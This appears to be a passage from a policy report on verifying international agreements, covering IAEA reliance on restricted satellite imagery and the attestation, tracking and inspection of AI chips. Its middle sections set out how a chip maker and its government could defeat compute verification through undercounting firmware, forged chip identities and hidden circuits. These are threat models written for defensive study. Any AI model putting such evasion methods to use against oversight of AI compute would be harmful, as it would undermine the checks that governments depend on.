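The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of highly enriched uranium within about a month, because a state could turn it into a weapon quickly. A 14-day delay would take up almost half of that time before an analyst saw the first picture. The indefinite hold lasted from 4 April to early July and also covered pictures taken since 9 March. Pictures released in July could still show that lorries had visited a tunnel in April, but by then it would be too late to request an inspection while the lorries were there.

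Planet's daily survey continues whether or not anyone places an order, so a complete archive could later supply images that were unavailable at the time. The sharpest satellites generally photograph a site only when a customer asks, so if a company refuses an order in April, there might be no sharp image from that month to buy in July.

American officials and members of Congress feared that Iran was using commercial images to target US forces. In May, CJR found no evidence that Iran had used any from American vendors. Iran had its own satellite images, and several news outlets reported that it also received Chinese ones. Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, said that competitors, including Chinese companies, quickly offered images of the same places after the American companies stopped offering them.

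A short delay is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Ships, aircraft and mobile launchers move, so a picture of them soon loses its value to an attacker. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center, told CJR that two weeks "solves the targeting problem" and that he was not sure the indefinite hold did. He suspected the real reason was embarrassment, since earlier images had revealed damage to American bases and helped journalists link a strike on a school to the United States. The public evidence does not show the government's motive.

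The area a restriction covers matters as well as the length of the delay. Protecting American bases in the Gulf might require restricting images of those bases. It is harder to see how a picture of a tunnel entrance at Isfahan would help Iran attack them, especially since Iran can already inspect its own tunnels. A narrower restriction could have protected the troops while keeping images of the nuclear sites available.

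### Vendors under different governments

The IAEA can reduce its dependence on the US government by buying from vendors in several countries. During the 2026 restrictions, researchers bought images from European, South American and Asian satellites, often through resellers. They had many images to choose from, but few other companies could match Planet's daily coverage, which had let the researchers discover events they weren't looking for.

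Having more vendors helps less if their governments act together. Suppose each of two companies has a 10 per cent chance of closing access in a given crisis. The agency has a 1 per cent chance of losing both if they decide independently, but a 10 per cent chance if one government always follows the other's lead. Airbus would not discuss its policy on the region with CJR, except to say that it complied with all applicable sanctions and export controls.

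A Chinese vendor would be less likely to follow an American request, but it would have to obey its own government and might be equally unhelpful if the agency were investigating a country friendly to China. Buying from China could also cause legal problems, since the United States sanctioned three Chinese companies in May 2026 for providing satellite imagery to Iran. Even so, a Chinese image would be valuable for authentication. If it agreed with an American image of the same site, a forger would have had to alter both, and the two governments would seldom want the same forgery.

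### Public satellites

Copernicus and Landsat images are free, so no vendor can refuse an order or learn that the IAEA is the customer. But the sharpest images from Copernicus's Sentinel-2 satellites have 10 m pixels, the same as SPOT's in 1986, although they come every few days and cover much more of the spectrum than SPOT's did. They could show a new building at Isfahan but are too coarse to show a lorry.

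Sentinel-1, the programme's radar satellite, partly made up for the missing commercial images in 2026. Bellingcat, an open-source investigations group, used Sentinel-1 data to map probable damage across Iran and the Gulf. Such maps show where something has changed, but analysts usually need a sharper image to find out what changed.

Public satellites are also subject to political control. On 26 May American officials asked the European Union to delay the release of some of its data, according to Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026). On 13 July the EU agreed to hold back Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 images of part of the Gulf of Oman for 24 hours. Geoawesome's *The EU Put a 24-Hour Delay on Copernicus Data* reports that the European Commission said the delay would last as long as necessary, and that the public documents gave no end or review date.

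The annex to the decision by the Council of the EU (2026) lists the coordinates of the restricted area, although Geoawesome also complains that the EU did not publish its boundary. The area is at sea, far from Isfahan and Iran's other inland nuclear sites, so the delay would have done almost no harm to the IAEA's work. The delay matters more as a precedent, because the EU restricted a public service at another government's request without publishing evidence that anyone had misused the images.

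The supply of public images also depends on uncertain funding. According to CJR, the Trump administration has withdrawn funding for the next Landsat mission and told NASA to study whether companies could take over the work. If they did, the IAEA would have to buy some of the images it now gets free.

### Contracts that guarantee access

The IAEA could instead pay for a guarantee that a vendor will deliver images even when it withholds them from other customers. This is reasonable in principle, because the agency can keep images confidential and can inspect nuclear sites without publishing pictures of, for example, American bases. But a vendor can't promise to deliver images if its government forbids it. The guarantee would be much stronger if the licensing government agreed in advance not to apply shutter control to images of listed nuclear sites delivered to the IAEA.

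Governments might hesitate to agree. Iran already accuses the agency of leaking information, and the United States might fear a leak in the other direction. Limiting the guarantee to small areas around nuclear sites would reduce the risk. The guarantee would also have to cover informal requests, since the 2026 restrictions did not rely on the formal power.

If a government insisted on delaying the delivery of images, the contract could require the company to send the IAEA a hash of each image on the day the satellite took it and the image itself later. A matching hash would show that the company had not altered the image while withholding it. The company could still alter the image before calculating the hash, but it would have to decide that day what to hide, before it knew what the IAEA might learn from other sources.

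Such a contract would have to require the company to keep photographing the sites during the delay. It would also give the company a list of places that interest the inspectors. The IAEA could make the list less revealing by including every declared nuclear site and many ordinary factories, though it would have to pay for pictures it did not need.

Some people want satellites that no government can influence through its purchases. Common Space, a non-profit co-founded by former Maxar manager Bill Greer, hopes to launch one for humanitarian groups and journalists. It is looking for a legal base outside American control and still has to raise the money. Such a satellite could give the IAEA another source of images, but the state that licensed it would have some power over what it could photograph.

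## How AI-chip attestation depends on the chip's maker

Under an agreement on AI, a chip maker could have more influence than a satellite company that sells inspectors pictures of the sites they are watching, because its chips would both do the restricted work and produce evidence about it. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the risks of advanced AI could lead even rival states to accept limits, such as a ban on widely deploying a powerful model before testing it. Developing such a model takes thousands of chips running for months. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre, but a count doesn't show what the chips are computing, and neither side would willingly hand over its models and code. The chips could instead report where they are, what software they are running or how much computing they have done, while revealing little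 else.

As of early December 2026, no treaty required AI chips to provide attestation. Baker and colleagues think reports from inside the chip could eventually leave less room for error than the five other verification methods they consider, which include sensors in data centres and whistleblower programmes. But they also expect severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers.

The closest existing method is attestation, in which a chip signs a statement about its identity and software that someone elsewhere can check. The American company Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers attestation on its data-centre processors and built the system for cloud customers. A hospital, for example, might want to know that a rented chip is genuine and correctly configured before sending it patient records. The hospital can rely on attestation without trusting the cloud company because it trusts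 Nvidia. An inspectorate would have to decide whether it could trust Nvidia too.

### From the factory to the verifier

According to Nvidia, each H100 chip is made with its own private key burned into fuses, which are tiny links in the silicon that can be set only once. Nvidia keeps the matching public key for the chip's certificate. On the newer Blackwell chips, no software, firmware (the chip's built-in software) or host computer can ever access the private key, according to Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*. But an outsider can't confirm that nobody copied the key during manufacturing, because Nvidia and its contractors control where the keys come from, which machines handle them and what records remain.

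The chip then has to show that its key belongs to a genuine Nvidia product. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chain of five certificates. The lowest is for an attestation key, which the chip derives while starting up and uses to sign its reports. The burned-in identity key signs that certificate, and an Nvidia authority that provisions new chips signs the identity key's certificate. The top two are a certificate for the chip model and Nvidia's root certificate.

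The verifier, the software that checks the chip's statement, compares the chip's certificate chain with its own stored copy of the root certificate, because a compromised host computer could supply a false one. This protects the verifier against the host but not against Nvidia, which issued the root certificate. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, a list of the checks its software performs, requires the chain to belong to Nvidia's own certificate system. For the separate security chips in some of its products, Nvidia does not support attestation certificates from anyone else.

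Several groups within one chipmaker may hold signing keys. Nvidia explains that, for its network switches, it manages the root key centrally and holds the next key down at its headquarters. Each manufacturing facility has its own signing keys, which it uses to certify individual devices. Nvidia's AI chips may not follow the same arrangement in every detail, but they also have a provisioning authority below the root. Anyone who controlled that authority's key could certify a false chip without using the root key.

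The third step is to measure the software by calculating a hash of each part. Code that nobody can change after manufacture runs first. It checks the next piece of firmware before starting it, and the chip accepts only firmware that Nvidia has signed. The verifier sends the chip a random number and requests a report. The chip includes that number in the report it signs, so the host cannot substitute an old report. The report contains 64 records, each with a hash of one component or setting.

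Nvidia decides what those records cover. They include the hardware configuration, the firmware, the chip's state at start-up and while running, and parts of the driver (the program a computer uses to operate the chip). They also include what Nvidia calls "signed opaque data", whose format is proprietary. Gu and colleagues could not establish which of two security processors inside the chip produces the report, because Nvidia's patents and a presentation about the chip identify different ones. They conclude that the lack of public specifications makes it hard to judge whether the system meets its security requirements.

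The checks on Nvidia's list don't cover the chip's location, the AI model it is training or how much computing it has done. An agreement would need additional functions to report these, and Nvidia would probably write them unless the agreement provided otherwise. The main processor, which may come from another company, is partly responsible for the application itself. Intel describes its own attestation service and Nvidia's, which checks the AI chip, as two independent verifiers, but both companies are subject to United States law.

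To interpret the hashes, the verifier compares them with reference measurements, the values that the approved software should produce. Nvidia generates these values when it builds each version of the driver and firmware, then signs them and stores them on its own servers. Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* calls them "golden" measurements. The verifier reads the version numbers in the chip's report, downloads the matching files, checks Nvidia's signature on them and compares the values. If a measurement is not among the permitted ones, the chip fails the check.

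A fault in 2024-era drivers shows how much attestation depends on the list. Nvidia had introduced a repair for some chips that permanently disables faulty memory channels by setting more fuses. The repair changed the chips' measurements, and older drivers did not recognise the new values, so genuine chips failed attestation. Nvidia told customers that this was not a security problem and advised them to install a newer driver. That advice was reasonable for a business, but an inspector who saw the same failure in a rival state's data centre would have had only the maker's word that a repair had caused it, and would have had to accept more of the maker's software to fix it.

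Under the standard that Nvidia follows, vouching for a device and supplying its reference measurements are separate roles that different organisations could perform. Nvidia performs both for its networking products, according to its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*.

Finally, the verifier checks whether Nvidia has revoked, or cancelled, any of the certificates. Nvidia runs an online service that reports this in real time, according to its *API Documentation*. The company can revoke the certificate for a chip or for a version of its driver or firmware. If it revokes a version's certificate, users must switch to a version that it has not revoked, according to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*. This helps when a version turns out to have a dangerous flaw, but it also means that a decision at Nvidia can cause software that passed one day to fail the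 next.

Nvidia also controls access to these services. It announced that from 15 August 2025 customers would need access keys, which require an Nvidia account, and that it would severely limit requests made without a key. Nvidia offers a free tier for research but forbids its use in production. Customers can also run the checks on their own premises, though their information about revoked certificates may then be out of date. *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product that locally stores reference and revocation data, which Nvidia supplies only under an agreement with the customer.

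An online check also gives the supplier information about the inspectors, as an order for a satellite picture does. Nvidia collects the internet address each request comes from and the unique identity of each chip being checked. If an inspectorate checked the same 500 chips every Monday and then asked about 40 others, the company could see that those 40 had attracted attention.

### What a maker could do for its government

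Suppose the United States and China agree that neither will train an AI model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations without joint testing, and that both have data centres full of Nvidia chips. Each chip counts its operations and signs the total. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, 100,000 of them would reach the limit in about 29 days.

The American government might order or persuade Nvidia to help it cheat. The simplest method would be to make the chips undercount. If they left one in five operations out of their count, the Americans could train for 36 days before the reported total reached the limit, by which time they would have used 1.25 × 10²⁶ operations. The signatures would still be valid, and comparing American chips with one another would not reveal the error, because every chip would have it.

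Attestation might not reveal the altered firmware to the Chinese inspectors, even though changing the counter changes the firmware's hash. It detects only software that is missing from the maker's list. Nvidia could sign the altered version and publish its hash as a reference measurement, and every chip running it would pass. Nvidia could describe the release as a routine bug fix, and the release might also fix real bugs.

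The maker could also create false identities. An American site might declare 100,000 chips but hold only 80,000, with a computer using valid keys and certificates to send reports for the other 20,000. The missing chips could be training a model at a secret site, where they would take about five months to reach the limit. Inspectors who relied on remote reports would find the declared number correct. A state could also use false identities to incriminate a rival. Nvidia could certify a nonexistent chip, and the American government could use that chip's key to sign a report of a forbidden training run and claim that the chip was in China.

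A hidden function in the circuits would be even harder to detect, because attestation measures software and settings, not wiring. An H100 has about 80 billion transistors, nearly 20 million times as many as the 1970s processor that Kütt and Glaser chose for their warhead detector. A tiny fraction of them could copy data, stop the counter or switch off the chip when a particular signal arrived. Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how to check a scanned chip against its design files.

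If the maker's government wanted to damage the agreement openly, the maker could refuse to cooperate. It could revoke the certificates of every chip in China, withhold reference measurements for the firmware version those chips use, or stop sending them security updates. Chinese data centres would then fail their checks although nobody there had changed anything. The inspectorate would at least notice the failures at once, as it does when a camera stops transmitting. But it might not know whom to blame, particularly if Nvidia attributed the revocations to a newly discovered flaw that it could not yet describe in public.

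The maker also learns about genuine flaws before most other people. Researchers usually tell the manufacturer first so it can prepare a fix, and Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to Nvidia. In the weeks or months before publication, a government that heard about a flaw from the maker could use it against the rival's chips while quietly securing its own.

The usefulness of these powers depends on where the chips are. Nvidia has little reason to help China hide a violation in a Chinese data centre, so American inspectors could take some comfort from an American company's control of the root key. The Chinese government would worry about spying, shutdown and false accusations. In an American data centre, the host and the maker answer to the same government and could cheat together, so Chinese inspectors would gain little from a signed report unless they could check it against evidence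 from another source. Whoever holds a chip may also try to defeat its protections, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that existing chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

American inspectors would face the same problem with Chinese-made chips that Chinese inspectors would face with Nvidia chips in Texas. If a Chinese data centre used Huawei chips and the agreement relied on Huawei's attestation, Huawei would issue the identities, sign the firmware and decide which measurements were correct. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have also required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them, so the government routinely learns of flaws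 early. An agreement that relied on each country's chipmaker to attest its own chips would therefore let both states cheat.

### What has actually happened

There is no public evidence that Nvidia has certified a false chip, approved firmware that misreports its work or hidden a function in a chip for any government. Its published documentation shows that it could do the first two. It could also hide a circuit, because it designs the chips and does not publish the designs. None of this shows that it intends to do so, and because its sales depend on customers in many countries, it would lose a great deal if somebody exposed such an act.

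Governments have nevertheless persuaded or bought suppliers before. The best-documented case is Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to well over a hundred countries. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly bought the company in 1970, and many of its customers received machines rigged so that the two agencies could read their messages. A certificate of authenticity would hardly have exposed this, since the machines were genuine Crypto AG products. The case is better evidence of what a government might try than of whether it would succeed against careful inspectors, because it involved encryption equipment and the buyers had not negotiated any inspection rights.

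Signing keys have also been stolen from their makers. Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that criminals used a stolen Nvidia certificate to make malicious software look legitimate. The certificate was for signing drivers and was unrelated to the root key for chips, which Nvidia presumably protects more carefully. Even so, the theft means that an inspectorate cannot treat a valid signature as proof that the maker approved what was signed, let alone that the maker acted honestly.

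The United States already uses its power to withhold supplies. It decides which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, and has changed the rules several times. As far as is publicly known, it has not told Nvidia to revoke the certificates of chips already in China, but a Chinese official reading the documentation would have good reason to ask what would prevent such an order.

### The dispute over the H20

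China publicly raised that kind of question in 2025 about Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market with reduced performance to comply with American export limits. Washington stopped sales in April and agreed in July to let them resume. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor" risks and provide supporting documents. The regulator noted that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to include tracking functions. It also claimed that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

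Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 5 August its chief security officer, David Reber, said the chips also had no kill switches or spyware. He argued against adding such controls, because hackers and hostile governments would try to exploit them. The Communist Party's newspaper, *People's Daily*, had meanwhile called on the company to provide convincing proof that its chips were safe.

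There were good reasons to doubt the accusation. The regulator published no technical evidence about the H20, and research showing that a chip could be given a capability is weak evidence that the H20 has it. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, expected remote location reports to require newly made chips or a second processor beside existing ones. Commentators also pointed out that China had reasons besides security to discourage purchases, because it wanted its companies to use domestic chips and was negotiating with Washington over trade.

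But nobody outside Nvidia could confirm the denial either. The H20 belongs to the same generation of chips as the H100, whose closed design Gu and colleagues found difficult to assess. Attestation could not have settled the matter, because it would have shown only that an H20 was a genuine Nvidia chip running Nvidia-approved software, which the Chinese regulator did not dispute. To answer the regulator's question, independent engineers would have needed the design files, the firmware's source code and a way to compare both with chips that customers had bought.

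In August 2025, without waiting for an answer, Chinese authorities discouraged companies from using the H20, especially for government work, and Nvidia reportedly told some of its suppliers to pause production. In September the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia made for China. The H20 then became less important. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the more powerful H200, and a year later Washington was still permitting these case by case, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The regulator does not appear to have published a technical finding confirming or refuting its accusation.

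### The Chip Security Act

The American proposals that worried the Chinese regulator include the Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025 to stop smugglers taking advanced AI chips to China. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. That version would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip sent to a foreign country or transferred within one. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether the chip has been illegally diverted, as far as is practicable with the techniques available when the act passes.

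The text lets the department choose the mechanism, which could be periodic inspections of the buyer's premises, statements from companies or signals from the chip itself. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a buyer could prepare for them. The criticism is fair, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason. If the department relied on statements from companies, it would be trusting the companies it was checking.

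Industry and lawmakers disagree about whether chips could report their own location. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately said the company could do it. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account. If Foster is right, an inspectorate should be cautious about relying on a maker's public statements about its chips, since the maker may have commercial reasons to understate their capabilities.

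By 5 December 2026, Congress was close to passing the measure but had not yet done so. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott's approval was the last one needed and that the text was expected within days. One of the other bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. If it passes, Nvidia chips entering China would mostly be older models.

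In July, Beijing denounced the plan to attach the three measures (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). In November, lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that Congress was more likely to act on the plan after reports that Nvidia's chief executive had had a relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence agent (*Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). The reports are not evidence about Nvidia's chips, but officials in both capitals now had stated reasons to doubt the company, which would make it an awkward choice as guarantor of a treaty between the two countries.

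### Finding a chip by timing its reply

In December 2025 Nvidia announced a software tool, now called Fleet Intelligence, that lets customers monitor the condition and performance of their chips across data centres. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters, according to Newsroom America, that the data can indicate which country a chip is in, but would not discuss whether the tool could prevent smuggling. The company described the service as optional, with customers installing the software themselves, and repeated that its chips contain no tracking hardware or kill switches. An honest company could use the tool to show where its chips are, but a smuggler could decline to install it.

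A compulsory system would probably work by timing signals. A computer at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that takes *t* milliseconds must have come from within

*d* = 300 × *t* / 2 kilometres.

If a landmark in Singapore receives a reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 600 km away. A reply from Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore, would take at least 17 milliseconds. A fast reply is therefore good evidence that the signing key is nearby, but a slow reply is weaker evidence that the key is far away, because a congested network can delay a reply from a chip that is where it should be.

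*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares timed signals with alternatives such as inventory software and video inspections. It finds that timed signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, would be the most robust and feasible approach, at a manageable but not trivial cost. The method would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has significant shortcomings that CSET thinks policymakers have not taken seriously enough.

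The distance calculation has the same weakness as attestation, because it measures the distance to whatever holds the key. If the maker had kept a copy of the key, the maker could answer from a server near the landmark while the chip was on another continent. This matters little to American export officials, who are looking for smugglers and assume that Nvidia is not involved in smuggling, but it would be a serious problem for Chinese inspectors trying to confirm that 100,000 American chips were at the site the United States had declared.

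### Is a location check a backdoor?

A backdoor is a hidden function, so a location check is not one if the law openly requires it, the maker documents it and the chip does nothing else in response to the signal. Supporters can also argue that the check reveals very little, and far less than most phones do. Scher and Thiergart note that such a system might disclose only a chip's general location, and the reply need not include any of the customer's data.

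Reber rejected the comparison with phones, arguing that a feature such as "find my phone" is optional software the user controls, whereas a function fixed in the hardware is a weakness the owner can never remove. By this test, Fleet Intelligence is acceptable, but a compulsory location check may not be. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument, since it sells more chips if foreign buyers don't fear them. But the engineering concern is real, because a chip that must respond to outsiders has at least one more piece of code in which an attacker might find a flaw.

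The more serious difficulty for a foreign buyer is that the firmware is closed. If the maker states that a signal only causes the chip to sign a number, the buyer has to trust that statement. The same channel might also carry an instruction to shut down, or a later update could add one. Someone who can see only the chip's replies may be unable to tell whether it has a kill switch as well as a location check. Baker and colleagues recognise this danger in verification tools that can double as enforcement tools. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, so that no single government could use the tool alone.

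Consent matters too. The IAEA's cameras also send data from inside a host's building, but few people call them backdoors, because the host agreed to them and had a chance to examine them. A location function could have the same status under a negotiated AI agreement. Under the Chip Security Act, however, the United States would impose it on foreign buyers to enforce American export rules. A Chinese official who first encountered the function as an export control would have reason to distrust it in a later treaty, even if the circuit were identical.

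The act would not provide the balance a treaty needs, either. It covers chips sent abroad but not those that stay in the United States, so it would give the US government information about other countries' data centres without giving them any about American ones. CSET recommends that a trusted third party run the landmark computers to avoid conflicts of interest, but it wants the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, to certify that party. This is sensible for enforcing American law, but China could hardly accept it as an independent check on the United States.

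## Checking AI chips without trusting their maker

An inspectorate that cannot trust a chip maker could take some of the chips apart, require a security module that no single company or government designed, or monitor only the data entering and leaving the data centre. Each option still requires trusting someone other than the maker, such as a laboratory, a team of engineers or the data centre's guards.

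### Taking chips apart

Engineers can check a chip's circuits by removing its layers one at a time and photographing each with an electron microscope. The semiconductor industry already does this to investigate faults and settle patent disputes, as Baker and colleagues point out. Inspectors would compare the photographs with the layout, the drawing the factory used to make the chip. They would then check that the layout matches the design, a written description of what the circuits do.

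Examining a chip this way destroys it, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Suppose a data centre holds 10,000 chips and the inspectors pick 300 at random. If someone has altered 100 of the chips, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − C(9,900, 300)/C(10,000, 300), or about 95 per cent, by the same formula used for choosing among identical warhead detectors. If someone has altered only five, the chance is about 14 per cent. At $30,000 each, the price Baker and colleagues use for an Nvidia H100, the sample would cost $9 million before any laboratory work. Finding at least one of five altered chips with 95 per cent confidence would mean destroying about 4,500 chips, worth $135 million.

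Five altered chips in 10,000 would add almost nothing to a secret training run. But Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, note that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful model. A sample of 300 chips would therefore be fairly good at exposing large-scale cheating by the host, but would do little to reassure a host that fears spying by the maker.

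These percentages also assume that the laboratory recognises every altered chip. Researchers have shown that someone can sabotage a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding or moving any circuit. Such changes are very hard to see, even with an electron microscope. If the laboratory recognised only half of the altered chips it examined, the chance of finding one of 100 altered chips would fall from 95 to about 78 per cent.

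Scanning is also slow, because a modern chip can have up to 100 layers with features a few nanometres wide. Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once, stripping each to a different layer and photographing it. This would work well if the maker had put the same backdoor in every chip, but much less well if only some chips were altered, because the laboratory would look at only one layer of each copy and could easily miss a change in another.

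A larger problem is that scanning, like comparing identical warhead detectors, cannot reveal a backdoor in the design itself. To find one, engineers from the other side would have to read the design and work out what each part could do, which is hardly practical for a whole AI chip. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest concentrating on a small security block, which experts might be able to check completely, partly by mathematical proof.

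Chip companies guard their designs closely and would object to showing them to a rival state's engineers. Baker and colleagues reply that companies may need to disclose less than it first appears, and that thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading companies' design information. But past theft would not persuade a company to give away the rest. It may be more practical to have a neutral organisation do the checking, as Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) propose in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*. They reviewed the known ways of checking chip manufacture and found that none gives enough protection on its own, so they recommend combining several and reserving the strictest checks for the most important chips.

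Researchers disagree about how much scanning could achieve. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the University of Oxford's AI governance group, describes verifying the entire structure of a finished leading-edge chip as infeasible. Baker and colleagues are more hopeful, but mainly about scanning small parts of a chip after further research. The two views are compatible if only the security block is scanned, but inspectors would still need some assurance that the rest of the chip could not bypass it.

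### Reference measurements made by both sides

A chip with trustworthy circuits can still run untrustworthy software. Attestation will not expose that software if a dishonest maker writes the list of reference measurements it is checked against. Baker and colleagues suggest that the host and the inspectorate produce the list together.

Engineers from both sides would review the firmware's source code and agree on a version. They would then run a simulated start-up on a computer that both sides accept, hash each component as it loads, and sign the resulting list. The inspectorate's software would compare each chip's report with this list instead of Nvidia's. Firmware that undercounted a chip's operations would fail the check, even if Nvidia had signed it.

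Simulating a chip's start-up should be affordable. An expert told Baker and colleagues that simulating an AI chip costs around 10,000 times as much as running the real one, which is too much for large jobs. But if a chip took ten seconds to start, simulating the start-up would cost about as much as running the chip for 28 hours, and the two sides would need to do it once for each version.

They would also need a computer to run the simulation on. Baker and colleagues suggest one with confidential computing, which keeps data secret from the machine's owner, so the host would not have to reveal its code. But confidential computing often depends on the same kind of attestation that the inspectors are trying to replace. The two sides would need another reason to trust that machine, such as having built or examined it together.

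A joint list also does not stop firmware from misreporting its own identity, because nothing measures the first code that runs on a chip. Baker and colleagues propose physically scanning the memory that holds this code on a sample of chips. The host could also load approved firmware for a check and replace it afterwards, so inspectors would need to query the chips at unpredictable times or make the approved firmware impossible to remove.

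The maker would still control the chips' identities, so a computer with valid Nvidia keys could impersonate missing chips and report the approved hashes. Inspectors would have to count the chips in person or, if the hardware allowed it, have each chip generate a new key in their presence.

A joint list would also delay urgent updates, because a company that discovered a dangerous flaw in its chips would have to wait for two governments' engineers to approve the repair. The delay would be shorter if the engineers had to review only the small part of the firmware that measures and reports. Baker and colleagues describe joint reference measurements as one option and report no trial of the method.

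### A jointly designed security module

The rival states could design a security block themselves instead of examining one that Nvidia designed. This is the idea behind flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, which Aarne and Petrie describe in work commissioned by ARIA, a British government research agency. A separate "guarantee processor" would sit beside the AI chip inside a tamper-indicating enclosure. It would report what the chip had done and could also enforce rules on what it did next.

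Aarne and Petrie consider three ways to make such a module acceptable to rivals. The quickest would be to adapt a commercial product, but companies rush products to market and often design them to resist attackers weaker than a state. Another is an open-source design, which would let anyone look for flaws. Volunteers and companies have already produced several open security components. However, experts can miss a subtle weakness in a finished design. The NSA, for example, is widely suspected of weakening an American standard for generating random numbers.

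The remaining option is for both sides to design a new module together and justify every choice to each other. Anyone who wanted an odd circuit for a secret reason would have to invent an innocent explanation that the other side's engineers accepted. Aarne and Petrie think this matters most for the enclosure, because engineers have fewer reliable methods for proving that an enclosure is secure than for checking software.

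If the two sides could not work together that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then be useless unless the Chinese one had a matching backdoor. Third countries could also rely on the pair if they did not expect the two governments to collude. But both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the circuit that compares the outputs. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one side's enclosure inside the other's.

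They give no firm price for duplication, but suppose for illustration that it might raise the cost of security from 5 per cent of the chip's price to 10 per cent. For a $30,000 chip, that would be a rise from $1,500 to $3,000. They think an increase of this size would not make the idea unworkable.

The factory making the modules would also need supervision. Under Aarne and Petrie's plan, representatives of each bloc would watch production, independent laboratories would test every processor, and engineers would examine about one finished device in 1,000 in detail. If someone had slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, these detailed examinations alone would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. Buyers would receive devices at random, so a cheat could not arrange to get the altered ones.

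A jointly designed module could report accurately and still miss data that the AI chip sends by another path. Baker and colleagues warn that inspectors would have to confirm that a trusted component controls the rest of the chip. Routing all the chip's connections through the guarantee processor would help, but inspectors would have to check the wiring, and the chip's maker would have to cooperate in designing it.

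The cryptography inside the module could also become obsolete, as it could in other monitoring equipment. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists this among the limits of the secure processing features in today's AI chips, and concludes that these features need more research and development before governments could rely on them for oversight.

New modules would not help with chips already in use. Harack and colleagues expect that new on-chip features would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's AI chips, and might need active participation from companies such as Nvidia and Huawei. Replacing existing chips early would be extremely expensive. Baker and colleagues calculate that 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. Research funding has been tiny by comparison, with $4.1 million in flexHEG grants in 2024.

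### Watching the cables

The inspectors could instead put their own equipment around the AI chips without ever trusting the chips themselves. Harack and colleagues favour this approach partly because the equipment can be simple. A device that copies and hashes network traffic does not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival states could produce it together in an older factory and test it thoroughly.

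*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) gives the most detailed plan. Cankaya works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, and presents the plan as a working draft for experts to criticise. The plan treats a group of AI servers as a closed area with only a few cables leading out. The inspectors' equipment copies everything on those cables and sends hashes of the data to the inspectorate. The host keeps the data and must produce parts of it when the inspectors ask.

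Like the junction box that Sandia tested at Springfields, this equipment branches a signal without interrupting it. The new difficulty is that the inspectors' device handles the host's secrets, and the host does not trust it. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, explain how the two sides could keep watch on each other:

1. A splitter made of fused glass fibres sends a copy of the light in the host's cable to the inspectors' device. It contains no electronics, so both sides can examine it under a microscope.
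2. The inspectors' device calculates a hash of each group of data packets.
3. Another splitter gives the host a copy of the outgoing hashes. The host calculates them again from its own data and confirms that the device has sent nothing else.
4. The device might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light pulses, so the host's equipment receives the hashes and sends them on at fixed intervals with its own laser.
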